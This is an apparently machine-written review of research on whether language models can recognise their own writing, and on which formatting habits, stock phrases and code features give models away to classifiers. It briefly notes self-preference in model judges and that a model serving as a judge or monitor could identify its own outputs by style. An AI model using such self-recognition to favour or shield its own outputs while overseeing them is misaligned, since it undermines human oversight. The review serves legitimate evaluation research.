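# Formatting habits and stock phrases as cues in language model self-recognition

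## What a self-recognition test asks, and what counts as a surface cue

Self-recognition is a large language model's ability to distinguish text it generated from text by another author when it has no record of having written it. Researchers test this by showing a model one or more texts and asking who wrote them. Studies since 2023 have disagreed on how well models do and on which cues they use when they answer correctly. Formatting and stock phrases are the most obvious candidates.

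In a simple self-recognition test, two models explain how to descale a kettle. One answer opens with "Certainly!", has a header for each stage and puts the key words of every bullet in bold. The other consists of three plain paragraphs. The next day, someone pastes both answers into a new conversation with one of the models and asks which one it wrote. Nothing from the first exchange carries over. The model has only the two texts, the question and whatever its training left in its weights, so it has to infer the author from the writing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this "amnesic authorship attribution" in *AwarenessBench*, a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities.

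A surface cue is a visible feature of a text that somebody could change without changing the content. Examples include Markdown (the plain-text codes for headers, bold type and lists), an opening word such as "Certainly!", a favourite phrase and the text's length. In program code, the usual examples are comments and docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function. Habits like these make up a house style when they recur in the outputs of one model or one developer's family of models. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to name the author of a text, and GPT-5 referred to a house style in its reasoning, saying that Claude often uses phrases like "not merely X but Y".

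Some possible cues are not on the surface. One is content, such as the advice in the kettle answer. Another is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a given model to predict. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so the model could in principle use perplexity to recognize it. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) tested whether that small chat model did so. Perplexity would have been a good predictor of which texts were the model's own, but its correlation with the model's answers was inconsistent and reached 0.16 at most.

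### The paired test and the individual test

Most studies use one of two formats, and *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses both. In the paired test, the user tells the model that its news summaries have been mixed up with summaries by others. The user provides an article and two summaries and asks, "Can you tell me which summary you wrote?" The model must answer "1" or "2", so chance accuracy is 50%. In the individual test, the model sees one summary and must answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it wrote it.

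In the paired test, the order of the two texts often affects the model's choice. Panickssery and colleagues therefore ran every pair twice, with the summaries swapped, and averaged the model's confidence over the two runs. Across questions about authorship and quality, changing the order changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. Llama 2 was thus choosing mostly by position. Without the swap, such a bias could look like self-recognition if a model's own summaries appeared more often in the position it favored.

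In the individual test, the model has no second text for comparison. A model that sees both kettle answers can go by which has more headers, but if it sees only one, it needs some idea of how many headers its own answers usually have. Scores are accordingly lower. Panickssery and colleagues saw recognition drop for all three of their models, and St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found lower median accuracy and a narrower spread in individual tests than in paired ones. They also found that median accuracy was higher when the texts were pasted into the user's message than when they were laid out as the model's own earlier replies.

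Studies word the question differently, which could affect how much models rely on surface cues. St. Amand and colleagues ask "Is this response your original output?" and tell the model that half of the texts in the pool are its own. In *Style, Not Self*, a study of Python code, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tell the model to go by its "coding style, naming conventions, and typical approach", which more or less directs it to surface cues. They do not tell it how many of the solutions are its own. A model without that information has some reason to answer "no" by default, since other authors wrote nearly all the code in the world. GPT-5 declined to answer on 5–10% of their items, typically with a statement that it could not know.

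### Scoring the yes/no answers

A habit of answering "no" can pass for skill if the test set contains more of other authors' texts than of the model's own. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by scoring the two groups separately and averaging:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of own texts claimed + share of others' texts disclaimed)

Suppose a test has 100 texts by the model being tested and 200 by others. If the model always answers "no", it is right about the 200 and wrong about the 100. Its raw accuracy is 200/300, or 66.7%, but its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%, which is chance level. The table adds two more invented models.

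| Invented model | Own texts claimed (of 100) | Others' texts claimed (of 200) | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 66.7% | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 100 | 200 | 33.3% | 50% |
| Some ability, says "yes" freely | 80 | 100 | 60% | 65% |

The only model in the table with any ability has a lower raw accuracy than the one that never answers "yes".

Real models come close to these extremes. Barkhordar and Thapa used the same proportions, with one of the model's own texts for every two by others. GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 items, yet its raw accuracy on the three sets of programming problems was between 61% and 66%. On one of those sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "yes" for 88% of its own solutions and 87% of the others'. Its raw accuracy was 38.4% and its balanced accuracy 50.9%. Ranking the two by raw accuracy would put GPT-5 far ahead, although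 neither showed a meaningful ability to recognize its own solutions.

The distortion grows with more authors. Bai and colleagues had ten models judge texts by all ten, so a model that always answered "no" would score 90%, which they took as their baseline. Most models scored below it, but that alone is weak evidence against recognition. A model that claimed all of its own texts and 12% of everyone else's would score 89.2%, below the baseline, despite a balanced accuracy of 94%. The F1 scores they also report support their negative conclusion better. F1 combines the share of a model's claims that are right with the share of its own texts that it claims, and it stayed below 30% for every model.

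Balanced accuracy can also miss a model's ability to recognize its own text. A model that always answers "no" gets 50% whether or not it can tell the texts apart, because the score counts only the final answer. Researchers with access to the probabilities behind the answers can check for a difference there. In the summary tests, GPT-4's average confidence in "yes" was below 0.2 for every source, including itself, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were above 0.7 for every source, including human authors. Panickssery and colleagues therefore divided a model's confidence on its own summary by the sum of its confidence on that summary and on a rival one. With made-up values of 0.04 and 0.01, the result is 0.8, a clear sign that the model distinguishes the two summaries even though it would have answered "no" to both. GPT-5 answered "no" every time on code, so asking it does not work, but its probabilities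 might still differ between its own code and other code.

### What has to hold before style can identify the author

A model can recognize itself by its formatting or phrasing only if the texts differ in style, the model responds to the difference, and it knows which habits are its own. Some of these conditions can hold without the others.

If both kettle answers had headers, bold bullets and a "Certainly!", formatting couldn't help the model tell them apart. Outputs often do differ, and separate classifiers trained on labelled outputs can identify the author of many texts and programs with high accuracy. But a classifier's success shows only that the information is in the text. Suppose the only difference between the two answers is that one model ends each bullet with a full stop and the other doesn't. A classifier would learn this difference within a few hundred examples, while the model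 under test might give the same answers with or without the full stops and score 50%. Barkhordar and Thapa found gaps of this kind on code, where a simple classifier scored well above chance on pairs where the models were guessing.

A model can also detect the difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. If it treats headers as the other model's habit and always picks the plain paragraphs, its score drops far below 50%. Ackerman and Panickssery found a similar error in the base version of Llama3-8b, which hasn't had the further training that makes a chat assistant. On two sets of news summaries, its own texts were longer than the human ones, but it treated greater length as a sign of human authorship. They think it detected that length separated the texts and guessed which author wrote the longer ones.

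In the most lopsided case, the judge had to identify a named model instead of itself. Barkhordar and Thapa showed GPT-5.3-Codex pairs of Python solutions, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked which was Opus's. It was right 7.8% of the time. Opus had put a docstring in only 7 of its 257 solutions, but GPT-5.3-Codex kept attributing the documented solution to Opus. Reversing every answer would have scored 92%. A result this far below chance is evidence that the judge separated the two styles well, and averaging it with other scores into "about chance" would hide that.

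Ackerman and Panickssery call the ability to detect consistent differences between two sets of texts "discriminability". They reserve "true" self-recognition for cases where the model uses knowledge of its own writing style. A high score does not prove true self-recognition, because a model may identify its own text by a rule that has nothing to do with itself. The best-documented such rule is the quality heuristic, the tendency to pick whichever text looks better as its own. A model that formats heavily and also rates heavy formatting highly would pick the right kettle answer without any knowledge of its habits. Pairing it with a model that formats even more heavily would reveal this, because it would then pick the other model's text.

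A model can rely on a surface cue and still have self-knowledge. If it has learned that its answers run long and have headers, and uses that to recognize them, it is using accurate information about its own writing. Ackerman and Panickssery make this point about the chat version of Llama3-8b, which used length as a cue in the correct direction. The apparent confound may have been knowledge of the kind of text it produces. Panickssery and colleagues similarly argue that if a model recognizes itself by its verbosity, verbosity is part of the explanation of its skill. However, a simple preference for longer texts would produce the same answers, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish that preference from self-knowledge.

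### Which self

"Did you write this?" has several readings, and which one a test measures depends on the alternatives it offers. St. Amand and colleagues list three meanings of "self" that a study could adopt: the same instance, the same family of models, or AI-generated text in general. If a person wrote the plain-paragraph kettle answer, the model only needs to spot the text that looks like AI output, and a header is enough to identify it. If a sibling model with the same house style wrote the other answer, headers don't help the model tell the two apart.

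Results vary with the source of the other text. In Panickssery and colleagues' paired test, all three models were better at telling their own summaries from human ones than from other models' summaries, and Llama 2 could effectively distinguish its own only from the human ones. That is compatible with Llama 2 recognizing machine-written summaries in general but not its own style.

It seems doubtful that knowing which family it belongs to is enough for a model to recognize its own outputs. Bai and colleagues suggest that this knowledge should in principle be enough, and they found that models generally had it, even when they got their exact version wrong. But a model may correctly answer that Anthropic developed it and still have no usable information on whether Anthropic's models write docstrings. The ten models in the study, given a list of all ten as candidates, named the right author about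 10% of the time, which is what guessing would yield.

### Early tests and what they left open

The question became prominent through work on models as judges of other models' writing. Evaluators often favour their own output, a tendency called self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues investigated whether this happens because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The XSUM summaries were single sentences of at most 30 words, and the CNN ones were three or four short highlights. In the paired test, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of the two other models and human writers with 73.5% accuracy. The study reports all three models as above 50%, but the weaker two were close to that level. GPT-3.5's average score was 0.535 on XSUM and 0.481 on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2's stayed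 within 0.02 of 0.5 on both. Fine-tuning on 500 examples later raised both models above 90%. The study uses "self" to mean only that the same model produced the text, and does not claim that the model has any notion of itself.

Before the test, Panickssery and colleagues deleted openers such as "Here are some highlights from the article", stripped bullets and numbering from the CNN summaries, and matched punctuation and capitalization to those in the human summaries. Markdown and stock openers therefore contributed little to GPT-4's 73.5% score. GPT-4 could still use length, vocabulary and sentence structure as cues, though a summary leaves little room for these to vary.

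Laine and colleagues (2024) used less constrained text in the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. The model continues the opening of a human-written text and later has to tell its continuation from the original. The texts came from varied sources, including the EU AI Act and Reddit. According to Ackerman and Panickssery, several larger models succeeded, but Llama2-7b-chat did not.

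Li and colleagues adapted the task for their benchmark, AwarenessBench, using questions that happen to distinguish self-recognition from discriminability. The model sees a human and a machine continuation labelled as the work of Entity 1 and Entity 2. One question asks which entity is the model itself. Another presents a new pair of texts and asks which entity wrote which, and a model can answer that by matching styles without recognizing either as its own. AwarenessBench combines the answers into a single self-recognition score per model, so part of a good score may reflect only the ability to match styles.

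The conclusions a score supports depend on how much of it comes from surface cues. A model that identifies its text by headers and a "Certainly!" has shown familiarity with its formatting. It may fail to recognize its text without the headers, and it may claim text from another model that imitates them. The score also does not imply that the model knows anything else about itself, such as its abilities or how it would act in a given situation.

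In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write "security questions" and collected answers from all ten. After discarding answers in which a model gave its name or its developer's, they asked each model to pick its own answer from sets of two, three or five. Models still exceeded 90% accuracy on some questions, but the answers behind the best scores often had a preamble, a refusal or a layout that no other model used. Across all questions, the researchers found no consistent self-recognition in any of the ten models. They add that a series of such questions could still let a model identify itself with high accuracy, so a model acting as judge or monitor could rely on its formatting habits even without other knowledge of how it writes.

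## What markdown, openers and word choice reveal to a trained classifier

A trained classifier can measure how much models differ in style. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, used one on ordinary chat answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Between November 2024 and February 2025, they collected 11,000 responses from each model, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. All the models received the same prompts, so the topic of a response didn't reveal which model wrote it.

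The classifier was LLM2vec, a language model adapted to turn a text into a list of numbers, with an extra layer that gives a probability for each of the five candidates. From the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each held-back response, it identified the right author 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With only two candidates, accuracy ranged from 97.2% for GPT-4o against DeepSeek-V3 to 99.9% for Gemini against DeepSeek-V3. BERT, a text model from 2018, reached 91.1% on the same five-way task, so the result doesn't depend on an especially strong classifier.

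Four smaller open-weight models trained to follow instructions (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) were about as easy to tell apart. The classifier identified the right one 96.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. To check whether it had merely learned something about one set of prompts, Sun and colleagues trained it on these models' responses to one of four prompt collections and tested it on responses to the other three. Accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 99.1%. Sampling settings, which control how a model picks each token from its list of likely ones, were much harder to detect. A classifier trying to tell which of two sampling methods Llama 3.1 8B had used was right at most 59.6% of the time.

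### Headers, bold type and first words

When a user asked how to cope with loneliness, GPT-4o wrote eleven numbered points, each with a bold label and a sentence or more of advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven numbered headings with short bullets under them, such as "Take online classes", and used no bold type. Sun and colleagues counted the bold, italics, headers, numbered lists, bullets and code blocks in every response. Their counts fit this example. Many of Claude's responses had no bold text or headers, while the other four models used both more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro stood out for its use of italics.

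The models also opened their responses differently. GPT-4o often began with "Certainly" or "Below is", and Claude with a reference to the prompt, such as "According to the text" or "Based on the text". When the researchers cut every response to its first token, the classifier was still right about half the time, both for the five chat models and for the four instruct models. Accuracy rose with more text and levelled off after about 256 tokens.

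Some of these openers depend on the prompts, though. Sun and colleagues took their prompts from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that includes questions about a supplied passage. The opener "According to the text" makes sense only in answers to those questions, so a prompt without a passage, such as a question about descaling a kettle, would never elicit it.

Other kinds of writing have less predictable openings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) measured four-word openers in stories and found that the median model's most common opener accounted for only 2.7–4.4% of openings. The highest share for any model was 22%. So even an opener unique to one model would identify few of a typical model's stories. Instructions to avoid clichés left the concentration largely intact or made it worse. The count also depends on what qualifies as an opener. A program can detect headers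 and lists by their markup, but *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses a language model to classify whether a response begins with a formulaic phrase.

Stock phrases also go out of date. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models such as DeepSeek and GPT-5 tend to favour "via" and "beyond" in academic paper titles. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, compares models with human writers on sixteen classes of stock marker, among them "delve", "reach out" and the "not X but Y" construction. The median model used six of the classes, including three of the best-known markers, no more often than the human writers did. The gap between models and humans was largest for em dashes, though the age of the human texts may explain part of it.

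Sun and colleagues asked whether models can be told apart from one another, which a comparison with human writing doesn't answer. A phrase can identify a model that uses it more than other models do, even if models on average use it no more than people do.

### From phrase counts to a guess at the author

It is hard to see which features LLM2vec uses, so Sun and colleagues also trained a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on TF-IDF scores. TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives a term a high score in a text if the term is frequent there and rare in the rest of the collection. In its basic form, the score of term t in text d is

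tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t))

where tf(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, N is the number of texts in the collection and df(t) is the number of texts that contain t.

Suppose the collection consists of four one-line replies. Model A wrote "Certainly, fill the kettle" and "Certainly, rinse the kettle". Model B wrote "Here, fill the kettle" and "Here, rinse the kettle". The words "the" and "kettle" are in all four replies, so they score ln(4/4) = 0 and drop out. The other words are each in two replies and score ln(4/2) ≈ 0.69 wherever they occur, so at this stage "fill" looks just as informative as "certainly".

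To tell the two models apart, logistic regression gives each word a weight, multiplies the weights by the scores and adds up the results. It then converts the total, z, into the probability that model A wrote the reply, using the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Both models use "fill" and "rinse" equally often, so those words end up with weights of zero. "Certainly" gets a positive weight, say +3, and "here" gets −3. For a new reply, "Certainly, empty the kettle", the total is 3 × 0.69 ≈ 2.1, which gives a probability of 89%. If a reply contained both "certainly" and "here", the two would cancel out and the probability would be 50%.

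Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the single words and two-word phrases in the real responses, with a set of weights for each model. It identified the correct model 85.5% of the time among the five chat models and 83.7% among the four instruct models. Counts of words and phrases ignore headers, bold type and nearly all word order, so word choice is enough to identify a model in most cases.

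The phrases with the largest weights were often transitions or words of emphasis. "Such as", "certainly" and "overall" pointed to GPT-4o, while "here", "according to" and "based on" pointed to Claude. Gemma's list included "let me" and "know if", presumably from closing offers like "let me know if you have questions". "Such as" was also on Llama's list when the classifier compared Llama with the other small models, so whether a phrase is characteristic of a model depends on the other candidates.

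### How much survives when the text changes

To find out where the information lies, Sun and colleagues altered the responses in several ways and measured accuracy again.

| What the classifier receives | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four instruct models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Special characters removed | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| Special characters removed, words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% |
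| Special characters removed, letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Markdown only | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% |

A new classifier was trained on each altered version of the texts, so the figures measure how much information about the author remains, not whether a reader used to the original style would still recognize the author. If every "Certainly" were replaced with "Absolutely", a retrained classifier would learn that "Absolutely" marks GPT-4o, but a reader who knew GPT-4o by its "Certainly" would lose that cue.

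Removing punctuation, markdown and extra spaces lowered the classifier's accuracy on the chat models by only 2 points. Putting the words in random order lowered it by another 6. Most of the information is therefore in which words a model uses and how often. This includes the most common words in English, such as "the", "and", "to" and "of", which Claude used much less than the other chat models did. Shuffling the letters removed nearly all of this information and left an accuracy of 39.1%. The five models' letter frequencies are almost identical, so the remaining accuracy may come partly from the length of the responses, which shuffling doesn't change.

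For the markdown test, the researchers kept the six kinds of formatting and replaced all other text with "xxx". A step in the kettle answer would become a number, a bold "xxx" and an ordinary "xxx". The classifier identified the right chat model from this masked text 73.1% of the time. For the base versions of the four small models, it was right only 38.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Base models mostly write plain text, so the distinctive formatting probably comes from instruction training.

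A classifier scores 73.1% from formatting alone, yet removing both formatting and punctuation from the full text lowers the score by only 2 points, because the cues overlap. A response by GPT-4o may have bold labels and also contain "such as" and "overall", and either the labels or the words could be enough to identify it. A small drop after removing a cue therefore doesn't mean the cue was uninformative, and a high score from one cue alone doesn't mean that a classifier with the whole text relies on it.

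The last three rows of the table are rewrites by another language model, GPT-4o mini. Accuracy stayed above 91% for paraphrases and translations, and Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice. But the paraphrases do not isolate meaning. The study's example, a paraphrase of GPT-4o's answer about loneliness, keeps all eleven numbered points and their bold labels, and its last sentence still begins "Remember, everyone experiences loneliness". The classifier reached 73.1% from formatting alone, so formatting probably contributes to the 91.4% for paraphrases. The one-paragraph summaries are better evidence that content differs, because they lose the lists along with much of the detail. The classifier still scored 58.1% on them, nearly three times chance.

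### When the prompt forbids markdown

A researcher can also ask the model not to produce formatting, rather than delete it afterwards. When Sun and colleagues told the four instruct models to answer in plain text without bold, italics, lists or markdown, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%. When they instead asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, it fell to 93.0%. Here too they trained the classifier on the new responses.

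A layout habit can persist even when a model is told to write in plain text. In one of their examples, a user wanted a replacement for Brie in a recipe. Under the plain-text instruction, GPT-4o named two cheeses in two sentences. Llama 3.1 8B still wrote a list of six, without bullets or bold type but with each cheese's name followed by a colon.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) argues that the em dash survives in a similar way. Twelve models from five providers wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to use flowing prose and no markdown. (Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on only three topics.) The instruction eliminated headings, bullets, bold type and numbered lists from eleven models' essays, while Claude Haiku 3.5 still used 0.9 such features per 1,000 words. It was less effective at removing em dashes.

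| Model | Markdown features, unrestricted | Em dashes, unrestricted | Em dashes, markdown forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.03 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 3.53 | 0.00 |
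| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Models differ in whether they keep using em dashes. The dashes persisted in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, nearly vanished from Claude Opus 4.6, and disappeared from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Freeburg therefore goes too far in saying that they persisted in every model except Meta's Llamas, which produced none to begin with. When Freeburg also explicitly banned em dashes, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped using them, while GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 produced 1.57.

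Freeburg proposes that models learn from markdown-heavy training data to mark boundaries with various dashes. In this account, a ban on markdown doesn't remove the em dash because it is also normal punctuation, and each developer's later training raises or lowers how often the model uses it. The evidence is thin. Freeburg could compare base and instruct versions in only one model family. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words and the instruct version wrote none, so later training removed the habit there. Freeburg concedes that the account is hard to test, since later training could explain either a high rate or a low one.

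The em dash is a weak cue on its own. At the measured rates, a 300-word answer by GPT-4.1 would have about three em dashes, and one by Llama would have none. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro would each have about one, so the count couldn't distinguish them. Eight human essays had between 0.33 and 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, a range that includes nearly all the models' rates. The rates also vary from run to run. Under the same unrestricted instruction, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.43 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second.

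The larger difference is between model versions. GPT-5.4 used roughly a seventh as many em dashes as GPT-4.1, so anyone who had learned to recognize OpenAI's models by their dashes would have misjudged the newer one.

### Code without comments

Code has a fixed syntax and less room for favourite phrases, but models can still differ in their comments, names and layout. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a C program that prints a single line. GPT-4o added a comment above the print statement and another beside the last instruction, while GPT-4.1 wrote the same program with no comments.

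Bisztray and colleagues gave 4,000 programming questions to eight models and trained classifiers on the resulting code. With comments left in, their best classifier reached 95.40% accuracy in choosing among five of the models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). When they removed the comments, their BERT classifier kept most of its accuracy, falling from 92.65% to 85.45% on the same task and from 94.75% to 91.62% on a choice between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. They still call comments the dominant cue, because no structural measure they tried, such as counts of syntax elements, changed the accuracy of their simpler classifiers by more than about 0.4 points.

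These scores may not carry over to new tasks. The 4,000 questions came from 300 templates, one of which, for example, asked for bubble sort on arrays of different sizes. Each model therefore solved each task about thirteen times, and the same task probably appeared in both the training and the validation data. A classifier could score well by learning how each model handles particular tasks, such as how GPT-4.1 writes bubble sort.

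Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, also had models repeat each task ten times, but they tested one of their classifiers on 500 programs for entirely new tasks. Its performance fell by only 1–2%. Their main data set had 50,000 programs by twenty models. They altered these programs with standard tools for minifying, which removes comments, spacing and formatting, and mangling, which replaces the names of variables and functions with short, uninformative ones.

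| Candidates | Original code | Mangled code |
|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-family models | 95.76% | 90.02% |
| Ten models | 93.60% | 89.68% |
| Twenty models | 85.95% | 83.61% |

The table gives the results of the study's own classifier, CodeT5-JSA. The abstract gives a higher figure, 88.5%, for twenty models. Tihanyi and colleagues describe the results for minified code as nearly identical to those for mangled code. They conclude that classifiers rely on a program's deeper structure and not on its surface, but their results support only the weaker claim that structure is sufficient. They list a separate training time for each version of the code, which suggests that they trained a new classifier each time. A classifier trained on mangled code cannot use the original names, but one trained on the original code may still rely on them heavily.

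A direct comparison of programs by GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini also found differences in both tokens and data flow, meaning how values pass from one variable to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, token overlap averaged 0.25 between programs by the same model and 0.04 between programs by different models. For data flow, the averages were 0.40 and 0.19.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, obtained code without comments in a different way, by forbidding comments in the prompt. Their 91,804 programs, some with comments and some without, were written in C, Go, Java and Python by versions of DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT. Forbidding comments has the same complication as the plain-text instruction for chat answers. A model that can't explain its code in comments may choose more descriptive names instead, so the two sets can differ in more than the comments.

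Their classifier tries to separate an author's style from the task. It first turns a program into a vector, h_base. A second component learns to extract the part that solutions to the same task have in common, h_com, whichever model wrote them. Subtracting one from the other leaves the part that should identify the author:

h_spec = h_base − h_com

If four models solve a problem with the same loop, the loop should end up in h_com and have little influence on the guess. Guo and colleagues report reliable attribution across their settings.

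### Family resemblance and inherited habits

Models from one developer share a recognizable style, but they don't write identically. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on four sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters), it picked the right size 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 96.3% for four models from different families. The 14- and 32-billion versions were the hardest pair to separate, at 63.1% accuracy, and the 14- and 72-billion versions were the easiest, at 85.5%.

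The effect was smaller on JavaScript. Tihanyi and colleagues' BERT classifier reached 97.9% accuracy when distinguishing five models from different families and 90.2% when distinguishing five from the GPT family. It mostly confused closely related models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

The words and phrases that models overuse most are also similar within model families and different between them. *Antislop* (2025) found this by comparing how often each one occurs in a model's stories and in human writing. The name "Elara", for example, was 85,513 times as frequent in stories by gemma-3-12b as in human text. The ratio is so large partly because the name is rare in human writing, and it doesn't show how many of the stories contain the name.

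Models in the same family can have different styles. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from the instruct version with 96.8% accuracy, although the instruct version is the base model with further training. Instruction training evidently changes a model's style a great deal, and the data for that training can come from another model.

Sun and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%. That matches the figure for the Qwen sizes, but chance is 50% with two candidates, so the classifier could barely tell these two models apart.

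In the reverse experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on responses by Llama and another on responses by Gemma. The classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, a model's style depended more on whose responses it had learned from than on its base model.

Sun and colleagues added Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic data, to the five chat models. They then left out one model at a time, trained the classifier on the other five and had it assign the missing model's responses to one of those five. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses and most of Claude's and Gemini's to ChatGPT, possibly because the other developers trained on text by ChatGPT, directly or through the web.

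The test shows which models have similar styles, but it can't establish whether one learned from another. The classifier had to attribute each response to one of the five models, even when none of them had written it. When ChatGPT was the missing model, the classifier attributed 55.9% of its responses to Phi-4, and nobody would infer from this that GPT-4o had learned from Phi-4.

Because models can inherit habits, a style can be typical of a model without being exclusive to it. A model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's answers may open with "Certainly!" as often as GPT-4o does.

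### From a classifier's score to a model's answer

These results don't show that a language model uses the cues when someone asks it about authorship. The classifier had 10,000 labelled responses from every candidate, while a model in a new conversation has none. Sun and colleagues' classifier did much worse with fewer examples, reaching only 40.3% on the four instruct models when trained on ten samples.

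Models can at least notice stylistic differences. Sun and colleagues showed GPT-4o pairs of responses, one by itself and one by Claude, labelled only as samples from two "distributions", and asked it to describe how the two differed. After 35 pairs, it described one as using headings, lists and bold type and the other as minimally formatted, which matched the counts. Claude, Grok and Gemini gave much the same description as judges. The researchers did not ask GPT-4o or Claude which of the two styles was its own.

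## Tests on unaltered text: which visible features models follow

The simplest way to test whether a model recognizes its own writing by formatting habits and stock phrases is to show it unaltered texts, ask which one it wrote, and check which features its answers correlate with.

Rule baselines help with that last step. Suppose a model finds its own kettle answer in 80% of pairs. If the rule "choose the answer with more headers" finds it in 95% of the same pairs, the model's score is no evidence that it used anything besides headers. If the rule finds it in only 50%, the model must have used something else.

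### Five models and seven rules

Barkhordar and Thapa applied this method to Python code from DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5, the only flagship model of the five. In March 2026, the models solved 257 short problems from MBPP, 164 from HumanEval and 150 data-analysis problems from DS-1000. The paired test used only MBPP, where the prompt allowed comments but did not require them, so each model could follow its own habits. The prompts for the other two sets told the models to include a docstring or comments and to use descriptive names, which made their styles more alike.

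GPT-5, Claude Haiku and Gemini documented nearly all their MBPP code, while Grok and DeepSeek wrote short, mostly undocumented functions.

| Model | Solutions with a docstring | Comments per solution | Lines per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 1.00 | 18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 1.30 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 2.55 | 19.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17% | 0.08 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | 0.33 | 8.5 |

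In the paired test, the evaluator saw the problem and two solutions in random order. Barkhordar and Thapa dropped pairs with identical solutions.

The researchers then scored seven rules on the same pairs. The rules are to choose the longer solution, the shorter one, the one with a docstring, the one without a docstring, the one with type hints (labels stating what kind of value a function takes or returns), the one without type hints, or the one with more comment lines. A tie earns half a point. GPT-5 and Grok, for example, had 238 usable pairs. In 199 of them only GPT-5's solution had a docstring, and in the other 39 both did, so "choose the docstring" scores (199 + 19.5) / 238 = 91.8% at finding GPT-5's code. The best of the seven rules has a built-in advantage over the model, because the researchers pick it after seeing the results.

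### The same model can succeed against one rival and fail against another

Barkhordar and Thapa tested 14 of the 20 possible combinations of evaluator and rival among five models. Grok 4 Fast became unavailable on the interface they were using before they could run the rest. The table orders the 14 combinations by how often the evaluator's solution was longer than the rival's. The last column shows how often the evaluator picked its own solution.

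| Evaluator | Rival | Own solution longer | Own solution picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok | 97% | 81.9% |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 95% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek | 94% | 78.8% |
| Claude Haiku | DeepSeek | 89% | 83.9% |
| Gemini | Claude Haiku | 75% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku | 67% | 47.9% |
| Gemini | GPT-5 | 53% | 50.0% |
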